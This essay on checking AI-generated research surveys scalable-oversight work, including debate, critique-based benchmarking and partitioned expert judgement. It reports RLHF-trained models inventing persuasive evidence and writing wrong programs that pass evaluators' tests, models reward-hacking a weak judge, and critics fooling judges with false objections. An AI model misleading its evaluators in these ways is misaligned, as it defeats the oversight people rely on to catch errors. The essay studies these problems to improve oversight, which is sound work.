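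Bad writing isn't a reliable sign that a result is wrong, either. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University called some of the manuscripts OpenAI released in October "AI slop" and said he would probably have deleted them if a stranger had emailed them to him. But the mathematician Andrew Sutherland expects most of the results to turn out correct or fixable, so a reader who deleted the badly written ones might discard valid theorems.

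Training can make the problem worse. Developers often use reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which rewards a model for answers that people rate highly. If people sometimes approve wrong answers, the model can earn more reward by becoming more convincing instead of more accurate. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether this happens under ordinary training, without anyone intending it.

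The study used two small models. One answered questions about long passages by choosing between two options and arguing for its choice, and the other wrote programs. For each task, evaluators judged the model's answers to 250 questions before and after RLHF, without knowing which version had written them. The 35 people who judged the reading answers had three minutes for each, and the ten students who judged the programs had ten minutes for each and could run their own tests. Both groups earned more for correct judgements.

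After RLHF the models were barely more accurate, but people approved their answers more often.

| Task and source of the reward | Rise in approval, in points | Evaluators' error rate, before and after | Wrong answers accepted, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, from human judgements of similar answers | 6.0 | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% |
| Reading, from chatbot users' general preferences | 9.4 | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% |
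| Programming, from passing two simple tests | 14.3 | 31.3%, 45.7% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

In the first row, evaluators did worse than chance. They were trying just as hard, since they used the full three minutes on reading questions and spent slightly longer on programs from the trained model. That model's wrong programs were harder to read, so evaluators had to rely on tests, and the programs often passed every test they wrote. The trained reading model invented more persuasive evidence and argued more consistently for wrong answers.

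As a check, Wen and colleagues also trained models with a reward for being correct. Those models became more accurate and misled people far less often, which suggests that the flawed reward caused the problem. The models are very small by today's standards, and a specialist given a week would surely do better than someone given three minutes. But the persuasion experiments of 2026, which used much stronger models, also found that people were barely more suspicious of chat partners who made a larger share of false claims.

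### Why most accepted breakthroughs can be false

Even good reviewers will accept many false claims if real breakthroughs are rare, as with the automatic screening of answers to unsolved questions. Suppose 50 of 1,000 claimed breakthroughs are real, and reviewers judge 90% of both real and false claims correctly. They accept 45 of the 50 real claims and 95 of the 950 false ones, so only about 32% of the 140 accepted claims are real.

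In general, if b is the share of claims that are real, s is the chance that reviewers accept a real claim, and f is the chance that they accept a false one, then:

share of accepted claims that are real = bs / (bs + (1 − b)f)

| Share of claims that are real | Share of accepted claims that are real, if reviewers are right 90% of the time | If they are right 99% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 8% | 50% |
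| 5% | 32% | 84% |
| 20% | 69% | 96% |
| 50% | 90% | 99% |

Misleading fluency increases f. In the programming experiment, RLHF made evaluators about 1.6 times as likely to accept a wrong answer. If f rose by the same factor in the example above, from 10% to 16%, only about 23% of the accepted claims would be real.

Adding a second reviewer helps a lot if the two make independent mistakes. If both have to approve a claim, they accept about 40 real claims and 10 false ones, so 81% of the accepted claims are real, but they also reject nearly a fifth of the real ones. Two experts with the same training may fall for the same convincing argument, and then the second adds little.

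Assuming that reviewers are right 90% of the time may also be generous. In 2014 and 2021, NeurIPS sent the same papers to two separate committees, which disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions. If each paper had a right decision and the committees made independent mistakes, each committee was right about 85% of the time. Kirgis and colleagues add that about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected if the conference had repeated the review. These committees were judging papers written by people, and they considered quality and importance as well as correctness.

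As with open problems, a developer can make many attempts and announce only the successes. If each bad paper has a 10% chance of acceptance, a developer who submits 20 has an 88% chance of getting at least one accepted.

### Two AI studies, judged by people who knew the answers

Kirgis and colleagues tried to make expert review more reliable by choosing unusually well-prepared reviewers. They gave AI agents research questions from two unpublished papers, then asked researchers who had written those papers to grade the results as if they were conference submissions. The agents could not look up the findings, and the reviewers had already spent months on the same questions.

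One question was how to control the personas that language models adopt. The other was how to detect when a model that makes predictions from tables is given data unlike what it was built for. Claude Opus 4.8 had six days for each, $3,000 of model use and extra computing power for experiments. It did all the engineering, including debugging the rented processors and running hundreds of experiments.

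The reviewers rejected both papers, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. They objected to the choice of data and to conclusions that did not follow from the evidence. In the second study, the agent tried a few signals from inside the model that did not work, and concluded that no such signal could work. The reviewer, Viet Nguyen, called this "a huge leap". Both reviewers also found the papers very hard to read, so at least in these two cases, bad research was still badly written. When the researchers repeated the second study with GPT-5.6 Sol and a different harness, it failed in much the same way.

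The reviewers knew that AI had written the papers and may have preferred their own approach to the question. Some of the lead researchers disclosed that they were publicly sceptical that AI would soon be able to improve itself rapidly. These biases probably did not decide the result, because AI reviewers raised many of the same objections and even the agent's own reviews never recommended acceptance. But two studies are a small sample, and developers have since released stronger models.

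This kind of review works well because the reviewers understand the problem better than the model does and know what a good answer looks like, so they can recognise a poor one. If a model found an answer that they had missed, they would lose much of that advantage, and their months of work might even make them slower to accept the answer. Each review also takes an expert days.

### Who discovered the enzyme system

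On 23 September 2026 Anthropic announced that Claude had discovered an unusual biological system in viruses that infect bacteria. The system involves a reverse transcriptase, an enzyme that copies RNA into DNA. One agent noticed a repeating pattern of DNA next to the gene for such an enzyme. Scientists developed the gene-editing tool CRISPR from a similar arrangement in microbes.

According to Scripps News' *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy*, 950 agents searched for 21 hours, picked out 3,500 enzymes and narrowed them to the 20 most compelling. Anthropic says this kind of analysis can take an experienced scientist weeks or months.

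Experts differed on how important the finding was. Feng Zhang, a pioneer of CRISPR, called it "genuinely intriguing" in Anthropic's own press release. Aaron Engelhart of the University of Minnesota found the results interesting but said they did not demonstrate gene editing or explain exactly what was happening. These views are compatible, because nobody yet knows what the system does. Shares in gene-editing companies fell soon after the announcement.

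The argument over novelty was harder to resolve. Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a computational biologist at the University of Copenhagen, said that he and his colleagues had studied the system for four years and had found the key pattern more than a year earlier. They had not published the pattern, but had shared important findings with Claude while using it to write code and draft manuscripts. The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026) quotes his concern that Anthropic had used this information to train later models.

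Anthropic replied that it knew of no published description of the system, that it had not trained Claude on user transcripts, and that its biologists had no access to them. NDTV's *Did AI Discover A New Gene-Editing Tool?* notes that there is no established evidence that Anthropic used Mestre's work. It also reports that Anthropic claimed credit only for the pattern and what it might mean, and acknowledged that earlier researchers had identified the enzyme.

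Both sides could be telling the truth. A reviewer who searched every journal would have found nothing and called the result new, although another group apparently already knew about it. Dated drafts could support Mestre's claim to have been first, but they would not show whether Claude had learned from him. Anthropic could test that by giving the same task to a version of Claude that finished training before Mestre's discovery. If the older version also found the pattern, Claude didn't need his work to find it. If it failed, it might just be a weaker model.

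### The 722 manuscripts

OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts on 6 October 2026, which fall into 372 groups of related results. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reports that the company gave an unreleased model roughly 4,000 problems and published the results it considered significant enough. On average, each result used about as much computing power as three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro.

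About 42% of the main results have formal proofs in Lean. If each group has one main result, about 216 still need people to check them. If two referees each spent a week on every result, the checking would take 432 weeks of work, or more than eight years for one person. The model took a few hours to produce each result. In June 2025 Tao said of long proofs by AI, "You can't hire enough humans to grade those" (The Decoder's *OpenAI’s math gold hints that AI may soon tackle even longer*). He was talking about school competition problems, which are much easier to grade than research.

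OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts within a day because of a sign error. Only one contained the error, but the other two relied on the same construction. The company also revised 14 more, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026). These 17 cases are only the first problems people found, so we cannot tell from them how many remain.

Nobody has been assigned to review the rest. OpenAI consulted an independent advisory group of mathematicians about how to publish the results. Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* reports that the group confirmed the breakthroughs, but International Business Times reports that it has not endorsed them. OpenAI has promised to add more formal proofs and to pay for workshops and conferences where researchers can study the results. Otherwise, review depends on mathematicians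 taking an interest in particular problems. Even choosing what to read takes effort, because the list of summaries is about 40 pages long.

Kevin Buzzard looked at 30 manuscripts in number theory, his own field. Only seven seemed relevant to him, and one had a formal proof. Melissa Lee of Monash University wrote that a colleague could not understand the paper on one of his favourite problems. If the people who care most about a problem can't follow its solution, there may be no better reviewer.

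Some questions were so specific, or so contrary to what experts believed, that several mathematicians suspected the model, rather than anyone at OpenAI, had chosen them. If so, reviewers also have to decide whether the question was worth asking, which they could usually take for granted with a famous conjecture.

If Sutherland is right that most of the results are sound, the base-rate problem is very different from the one in the earlier example. Suppose 90% of the 216 unformalised results are correct and reviewers are right 90% of the time. They would accept about two wrong results and reject about 19 correct ones. Reviewers who treat these results with the suspicion that a typical claimed breakthrough deserves could therefore do more harm by rejecting good work than by accepting bad work.

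A result can also be true even if its proof is wrong. One OpenAI manuscript claims that the Riemann zeta function has no zeros with real part above 7/8. The Riemann hypothesis implies this, so a proof of the hypothesis would establish the claim even if OpenAI's argument failed. A mathematician who wants to use OpenAI's method elsewhere would still need to know whether that argument works.

### Experts who only rule things out

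Some questions need more knowledge than any one expert has. A cardiologist who can't diagnose a patient may still be sure that the problem isn't the heart. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (Yin, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) shows how to measure a model's accuracy from such partial judgements, without anyone knowing the right answers.

Each question has K possible answers, exactly one of which is right, and each answer belongs to a different expert's field. The tester picks one expert at random and asks whether the right answer belongs to their field. If the expert says yes, the tester has the right answer. If the expert says no, the tester has ruled out one wrong answer, which was equally likely to be any of the K − 1 wrong answers.

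Now suppose the model's accuracy is A. It answers wrongly with probability 1 − A. When it does, there is a 1 in K − 1 chance that its answer is the one the expert ruled out. If r is the share of the model's answers that land on the ruled-out option, then:

r = (1 − A) / (K − 1)

Rearranging gives:

A = 1 − (K − 1) × r

Suppose each question has four options and the model picks the ruled-out one 5% of the time. Its accuracy is then 1 − 3 × 0.05, or 85%. The tester can calculate this without knowing the right answer to any question.

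The estimate is less precise than one from a full answer key. To match the precision of n questions with known answers, the tester needs n × (1 + (K − 2)/A) questions with one option ruled out, where K is the number of options and A is the accuracy. That is about 3.4 times as many questions with four options and 85% accuracy, and about 65 times as many with 16 options and 22% accuracy.

Yin and colleagues tested the method on benchmarks with known answers to compare its estimates with the real scores. The middle column of the table uses 300 questions (120 for GPQA), each with one wrong option ruled out. The last column combines known answers with a larger number of ruled-out options.

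| Benchmark | Score with the full answer key | Estimate from ruled-out options only | Estimate from both |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro (general knowledge) | 78.0% | 77.0% | 78.0% |
| MedQA-USMLE (medical exams) | 92.7% | 92.7% | 91.9% |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 59.5% | 59.2% | 65.1% |
| MATH (competition problems) | 44.2% | 48.4% | 44.9% |
| MATH, with step-by-step reasoning | 83.9% | 80.4% | 83.9% |

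These figures are averages of three runs, so they don't show how much single runs varied. On MMLU-Pro, the estimates from ruled-out options alone had a standard deviation of 12.5 points between runs, compared with 1.6 for the combined estimates. The researchers also used partial judgements to guide the automatic design of AI agents, and these agents did better on three benchmarks than agents designed by hand.

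The researchers simulated the experts' judgements from the known answers, so the experts never made a mistake. Real experts would, and the formula multiplies their errors by K − 1. If a model is always right but the expert rules out the correct answer in 2% of cases, the model appears to be 94% accurate with four options and only 70% accurate with 16. The method is therefore most likely to underrate models that have become better than the experts, which are the models people would need it for. Yin and colleagues suggest that existing methods for handling noisy or biased judgements could help.

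The method also needs a list of options that includes the right answer. If a patient has a disease that nobody has described before, every specialist can honestly rule out their own field, and the formula will still give the model some credit for a wrong diagnosis. Some open-ended problems fit the format, such as finding a fault in a large piece of software, where engineers can each rule out the part they maintain, but long proofs and new theories usually don't. Even where the method works, it measures how often a model is right across many questions, so a doctor still has to decide whether to believe a single patient's surprising diagnosis.

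## Debate, critique and weaker judges

A reviewer who cannot check a whole proof may still be able to rule on one disputed step. Finding that step is hard, but another AI model can help by acting as a critic. A weaker judge can then assess a stronger model's work, if the critic finds the errors and the judge recognises them when shown.

### Where the idea came from

In *AI safety via debate* (2018), Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed having two equally capable AI systems argue for opposite answers in front of a human judge. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes the central insight of debate as the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie. If that is true, the honest side should usually win, and the judge can learn the right answer without being able to work it out alone. The 2018 paper left open whether people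 could follow such debates.

Bowman and colleagues studied a simpler arrangement in *Measuring progress on scalable oversight for large language models* (2022). Non-experts answer hard questions with a model's help, and researchers compare their answers with those of experts. This shows whether the help works, but it requires experts who know the answers, so researchers can only use it to prepare for questions that nobody can answer.

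In *Scalable AI safety via doubly-efficient debate* (2024), Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras proved that, for a broad class of problems, a judge with modest computing power can settle disputes between debaters who can solve problems the judge cannot. The honest debater also needs only a manageable amount of computing power, even if the dishonest one has far more.

A judge can settle a dispute over a long calculation by checking a single step. Suppose two models disagree about the result of a 1,024-step calculation. The judge asks both for the value after step 512. If they agree on it, the dispute must lie in the second half; otherwise, it lies in the first. Each question halves the disputed stretch, so after ten questions only one step remains, which the judge can work out alone.

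Most arguments do not divide so neatly. A dishonest debater might make a persuasive argument that is too tangled for the judge to evaluate. In 2025, Brown-Cohen and colleagues proposed another form of debate to reduce that risk. A debater can also exploit any mistake that the judge makes regularly.

### Critique-resilient benchmarking

Marro and colleagues use the same idea to compare models when people cannot write an answer key. Their method, critique-resilient benchmarking, works as follows:

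1. A model receives an area of mathematics, writes a question and answers it.
2. Every other model may attack the question or the answer. It can claim that the answer is wrong, that the question is badly posed, or that the answer leaves out too much to be checkable. If even one criticism stands, the question is out.
3. The other models answer the questions that survive. The author wins against any model that gives no answer. Otherwise, it either accepts the answer or criticises it, giving a witness of error.
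4. The author and the answering model discuss the criticism for up to five turns each.
5. The models not involved in the dispute vote on it. A unanimous verdict is final, and people decide the rest after reading the criticism, the witness and the discussion.

One dispute concerned operators, which are roughly matrices with infinitely many rows and columns. An answer called a quantity the "trace norm", and the critic pointed out that it was the Hilbert–Schmidt norm. A judge can confirm this from a textbook without following the rest of the answer. The answering model conceded, and five of the six judges upheld the criticism. The sixth, GPT-3.5 Turbo, wrote that the criticism was valid but voted against it.

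The results then go into a Bradley–Terry model, a standard way to turn wins and losses into ratings:

P(answer survives) = 1 / (1 + e^−(β − α − δ))

Here β is the strength of the answering model, α is the author's strength at writing questions and finding errors, and δ is how much harder the question is than that author's usual ones. If β is 2 and both α and δ are 0.5, the exponent is −1 and the answer has a 73% chance of surviving. A model with β = 0 would have a 27% chance on the same question. This is the Elo formula in different units, where one unit of β equals about 174 Elo points.

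The formula cannot separate an author's two skills. An answer may survive because the question was easy or because the author missed a mistake, and the recorded result is the same in both cases. Marro and colleagues therefore combine both skills in α.

### How much the experiment shows

The experiment used eight models, ranging from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5.2, and 44 areas of mathematics. Each model wrote one question per area, for a total of 352 questions, and each question was given to the other seven models to answer.

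| Stage | Pairs of question and answering model |
|---|---|
| All possible pairs | 2,464 |
| Left after removing faulty questions | 1,897 |
| The model gave an answer | 1,819 |
| The author accepted the answer | 1,201 |
| The author criticised the answer | 618 |
| People had to settle the dispute | 44 |

People spent about 90 hours judging claims. They ruled on 186 claims in total, including those from disputes about the questions themselves, preliminary experiments and earlier attempts at questions. If the 90 hours cover all 186, each claim took about half an hour.

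Disputes about research would take longer to judge, but this approach could still save experts a lot of time. Suppose each of the roughly 216 OpenAI results without formal proofs led to one dispute, and each dispute took an expert a full day. The judging would take about 43 working weeks, a tenth of the 432 weeks that two referees per result would need. But the judges would catch only the errors that critics had found.

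Marro and colleagues compared their ranking of the eight models with scores on three mathematics contests. The rank correlations were 0.82 to 0.85, where 1 means an identical order. Four of the models scored 82–98% on the contests and the other four scored 1–28%, so a ranking that put the first four above the others but ordered each group at random would still have an average correlation of 0.76. The result therefore shows that the method can tell strong models from weak ones, but gives little evidence about whether it can separate the best models from each other.

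A better sign is that the ratings correctly predicted 92% of results on questions left out of the calculation, compared with 65% for always guessing that the answer would survive.

The researchers also replaced the human judges with each of the eight models in turn. With three of them, including GPT-3.5, the ranking of answering models did not change. With the other five, the correlation with the original ranking was 0.976, which for eight models means that two adjacent models swapped places. The researchers conclude that judging disputes is easier than answering the questions, which may be true. But changing the judge could hardly have affected the ranking, because people had decided only 44 of the 1,897 results, plus 17 disputes about whether a question should count.

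A further test used the stronger GPT-5.4 as a stand-in for the truth. By that standard, GPT-3.5 answered only 16% of the questions correctly but judged 95% of the critiques correctly. However, high agreement is easier to reach when most critiques are sound. Unanimous panels had upheld 566 critiques and rejected only 10, so a judge that upheld every critique would also have done well on those.

An answer can survive criticism and still be wrong. GPT-5.4 compared pairs of surviving answers to the same question and found contradictions in 160 of 3,779 pairs (4.2%), so at least one answer in each was wrong. The rate was 14–18% for pairs involving GPT-3.5 and at most 0.4% among the four strongest models. The low rate among strong models is encouraging but does not rule out shared errors, because two models that make the same mistake do not contradict each other.

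The experiment also did not show that any of the models was better than its human judges at the disputed mathematics. Many of the questions resemble university exercises, such as finding the singular points of a given curve. In superhuman work, the judge might be unable to assess even a single disputed step.

### When debate helps a judge

Researchers often compare debate with "consultancy", in which a single model argues for an answer and the judge may ask it questions. This comparison can overstate debate's advantage because in many experiments the consultant must defend a wrong answer half the time. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) cites evidence that human judges made many of their mistakes because the consultant obscured the relevant evidence.

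Early results depended heavily on what the judge could see. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) recount in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* that debate worked well when the debaters could read a passage that the judge could not, because they quoted the relevant parts. The advantage shrank when the judge could read it too. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024) extended the tests to mathematics, coding and logic, and found smaller gains over consultancy. These tests are more relevant to superhuman work, where the judge usually has the whole proof but cannot evaluate it.

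Elasky and colleagues studied when debate helps such a judge. One model proposed a solution to a programming problem or visual puzzle, a critic agreed or disagreed with it, and a weaker model judged whether the solution was correct. Debate scored 7 to 16 points higher than consultancy for three of five pairs of models and made no difference for the other two. The score gives equal weight to recognising right and wrong solutions.

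In the three successful pairs, the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge checked the critic's claims. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judges tended to summarise the critic's opinion instead of testing it. Under consultancy, one of these judges had checked 67–82% of the solutions it judged correctly, but with a critic it checked only 16–31%. Five pairs are too few to establish a general rule. The two unsuccessful pairs also lacked both a better critic and a judge that reliably tested its claims, so the study cannot show which matters more.

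Where debate worked, it mostly stopped judges from accepting wrong solutions. For example, the critic might supply an input that made a program fail. Further rounds of argument added no measurable benefit, so anyone screening many results could get most of the benefit by asking for one criticism of each.

People also seem to benefit from debate. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) tested 507 people and several models as judges on little-known scientific and technical developments. The judges chose between a true and a false statement, read a debate in which two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 defended one statement each, and then chose again.

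| Judge | Correct before the debate | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| People judging alone | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Groups of people, with votes weighted by confidence | 45.8% | 65.3% |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.8% | 90.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 78.9% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 72.3% | 47.5% |

Both human gains, GPT-5.2's gain and Gemma's fall were statistically significant. Consultancy did not help people, whose accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%. But the people in the debate group had started below the 50% expected from guessing, partly because the researchers had made sure that about half of them held a false belief about the topic. A debate that merely left everyone unsure would have raised their accuracy to 50%, so less than half of the 16-point gain is clearly due to better judgement.

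The paper's title also draws too sharp a contrast. Most of the models already knew the answers, so a debate could lower their accuracy much more than raise it. When the researchers instructed half of the model judges to hold false beliefs, Gemini 2.5 Pro improved from 50% to 60%. An instruction is a poor substitute for a real belief, but the result suggests that a judge's starting knowledge matters as much as whether the judge is human.

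### Settling disagreements together

Jiang and colleagues found a setting where debate did badly. They chose 620 difficult questions on which two strong models disagreed and one of them was right. In one version, each model defended its answer to a weak judge. In the other, the two models looked for the point that caused their disagreement, and either could change its answer.

| What the judge had | Average accuracy |
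|---|---|
| No help | 19.6% |
| A debate between the two models | 49.2% |
| Separate advice from each model | 57.0% |
| A joint attempt to resolve the disagreement | 62.1% |

The debate result is about what a judge would get by choosing between the two answers at random. The joint attempts did better, but the judges contributed very little to them. The two models agreed on an answer in nearly every case, and the judge adopted it in 605 of 607. The better model of each pair had been right 64.6% of the time on its own, so a judge who knew which model was better could have used its answer without the discussion.

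The method also assumes that both models are looking for the truth, so it is a poor check on a model that might be misleading people. Even honest models sometimes talked each other into the wrong answer.

These findings are more consistent with those of Elasky and colleagues than they first appear. When Jiang and colleagues compared judges of different strengths, working together scored 6.3 points higher than debate with the weakest judges and about three points lower with stronger ones. A judge who cannot check either side's claims can only decide whom to believe, and an agreed answer makes that choice easier. Debate helps when an opponent raises a claim that the judge can check but would not have thought of. It therefore probably works best when the judge is weaker than the debaters, but not by too much.

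### How far apart judge and author can be

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, tried to measure how oversight depends on that gap. They gave models separate Elo ratings as debaters and as judges. On a set of questions about common misconceptions, more capable models were better judges but no better at misleading a judge through debate. This makes sense because a more skilful liar also faces a more skilful opponent. On another set of questions, ability made little difference in either role.

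They then considered a chain in which a trusted model oversees a slightly stronger one, which in turn oversees an even stronger one. For a total gap of 400 Elo points in general ability, they estimated that debate would succeed 51.7% of the time, and less often with stronger systems. In chess, a player 400 points behind can expect a score of only 9%, so debate helps the weaker side a lot. But every step in the chain has to work, so three steps that each succeed 80% of the time will all succeed only 51% of the time, which is far too low for a laboratory to rely on.

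Training on a weak judge's verdicts can also teach a model to fool that judge, as RLHF did with human evaluators. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a Gemini model on mathematics problems, with a weaker, fixed Gemini model deciding which solutions to reward. Without a critic, the judge approved more and more solutions while the share that were correct fell. The judge kept roughly its original accuracy for much longer when a critic was added.

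| Training | Highest accuracy reached |
|---|---|
| Judge alone | 72.6% |
| Judge with a critic | 74.7% |
| Answer key | 77.3% |

The gain in accuracy is small, but the stability matters more for problems without an answer key, where nobody can tell when to stop training. When critics could write as much as they liked, their criticisms grew longer and won almost every time, because the judge favoured length. Kenton and colleagues had to limit them to 150 words, which may also have excluded some useful explanations.

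In a similar experiment that year, Wells and colleagues found that critics learned to fool the judge with false objections, although the models' solutions became more accurate. Kenton and colleagues suggest that the results may differ because the two studies used different problems. The model in the Wells study had largely mastered its problems at the start, and Kenton and colleagues think this is why the Wells team shortened its reasoning to leave room for improvement. Nobody has tested both set-ups on the same problems, so this explanation remains uncertain.

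### Judges with the same blind spots

As with human reviewers, adding judges helps much less if they all make the same mistakes. If six judges each make independent mistakes in 10% of disputes, all six will be wrong about once in a million disputes. But if one dispute in 20 depends on a misconception they all share, they will be unanimously wrong at least 5% of the time. In critique-resilient benchmarking, such a verdict would never reach a person. The critics might share the misconception too, and then there would be no dispute to judge.

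None of these studies directly measured how often different companies' models make the same mistakes. The nearest evidence comes from Carro and colleagues, who let panels of models discuss a debate before giving a final answer. Some panels contained only copies of Claude Sonnet 4, and others mixed models from three companies. The researchers instructed some judges to start with a true belief and others with a false one.

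In three-judge panels of identical models, judges in the minority changed their answers 25% of the time, compared with 8% for those in the majority. When the panel had to reach a consensus, the minority switched to the majority's answer 54% of the time. The majority swayed minority judges whether or not it was right. Minority judges who started with the correct answer gave it up in 26% of cases, while those who started with the wrong answer corrected it in only 18%. In panels that mixed different models, these last two figures were roughly reversed.

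Discussion raised the accuracy of mixed seven-judge panels from 58% to 64%, while panels of identical models got slightly worse. Expanding panels from three judges to seven did not significantly change their final accuracy. The mixed panels also had different simulated backgrounds, so using different models may not explain all of the gain. Still, anyone setting up a panel should probably choose varied judges before adding more of them, and have them vote separately instead of pressing them to agree.

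*Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* proposes that a person who has an answer from only one model should accept it only after it passes a series of checks, each with a limited chance of letting a false claim through. As with multiple judges, extra checks add little if they all rely on the same mistaken assumption.

Yang, Fu and colleagues (*Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision*, 2026) similarly warn that the feedback used to train models becomes more vulnerable to shared errors as it relies less on independent evidence. Judges can reduce the problem by asking critics for evidence that doesn't depend on any model's opinion. If a critic claims that a program fails on a certain input, someone can run the program on that input, and if it claims that a formula is false for n = 7, someone can do the arithmetic. An objection that a drug target seems implausible can't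 be checked this way, and if a panel of models all find the objection convincing, they may agree only because they learned from the same papers.
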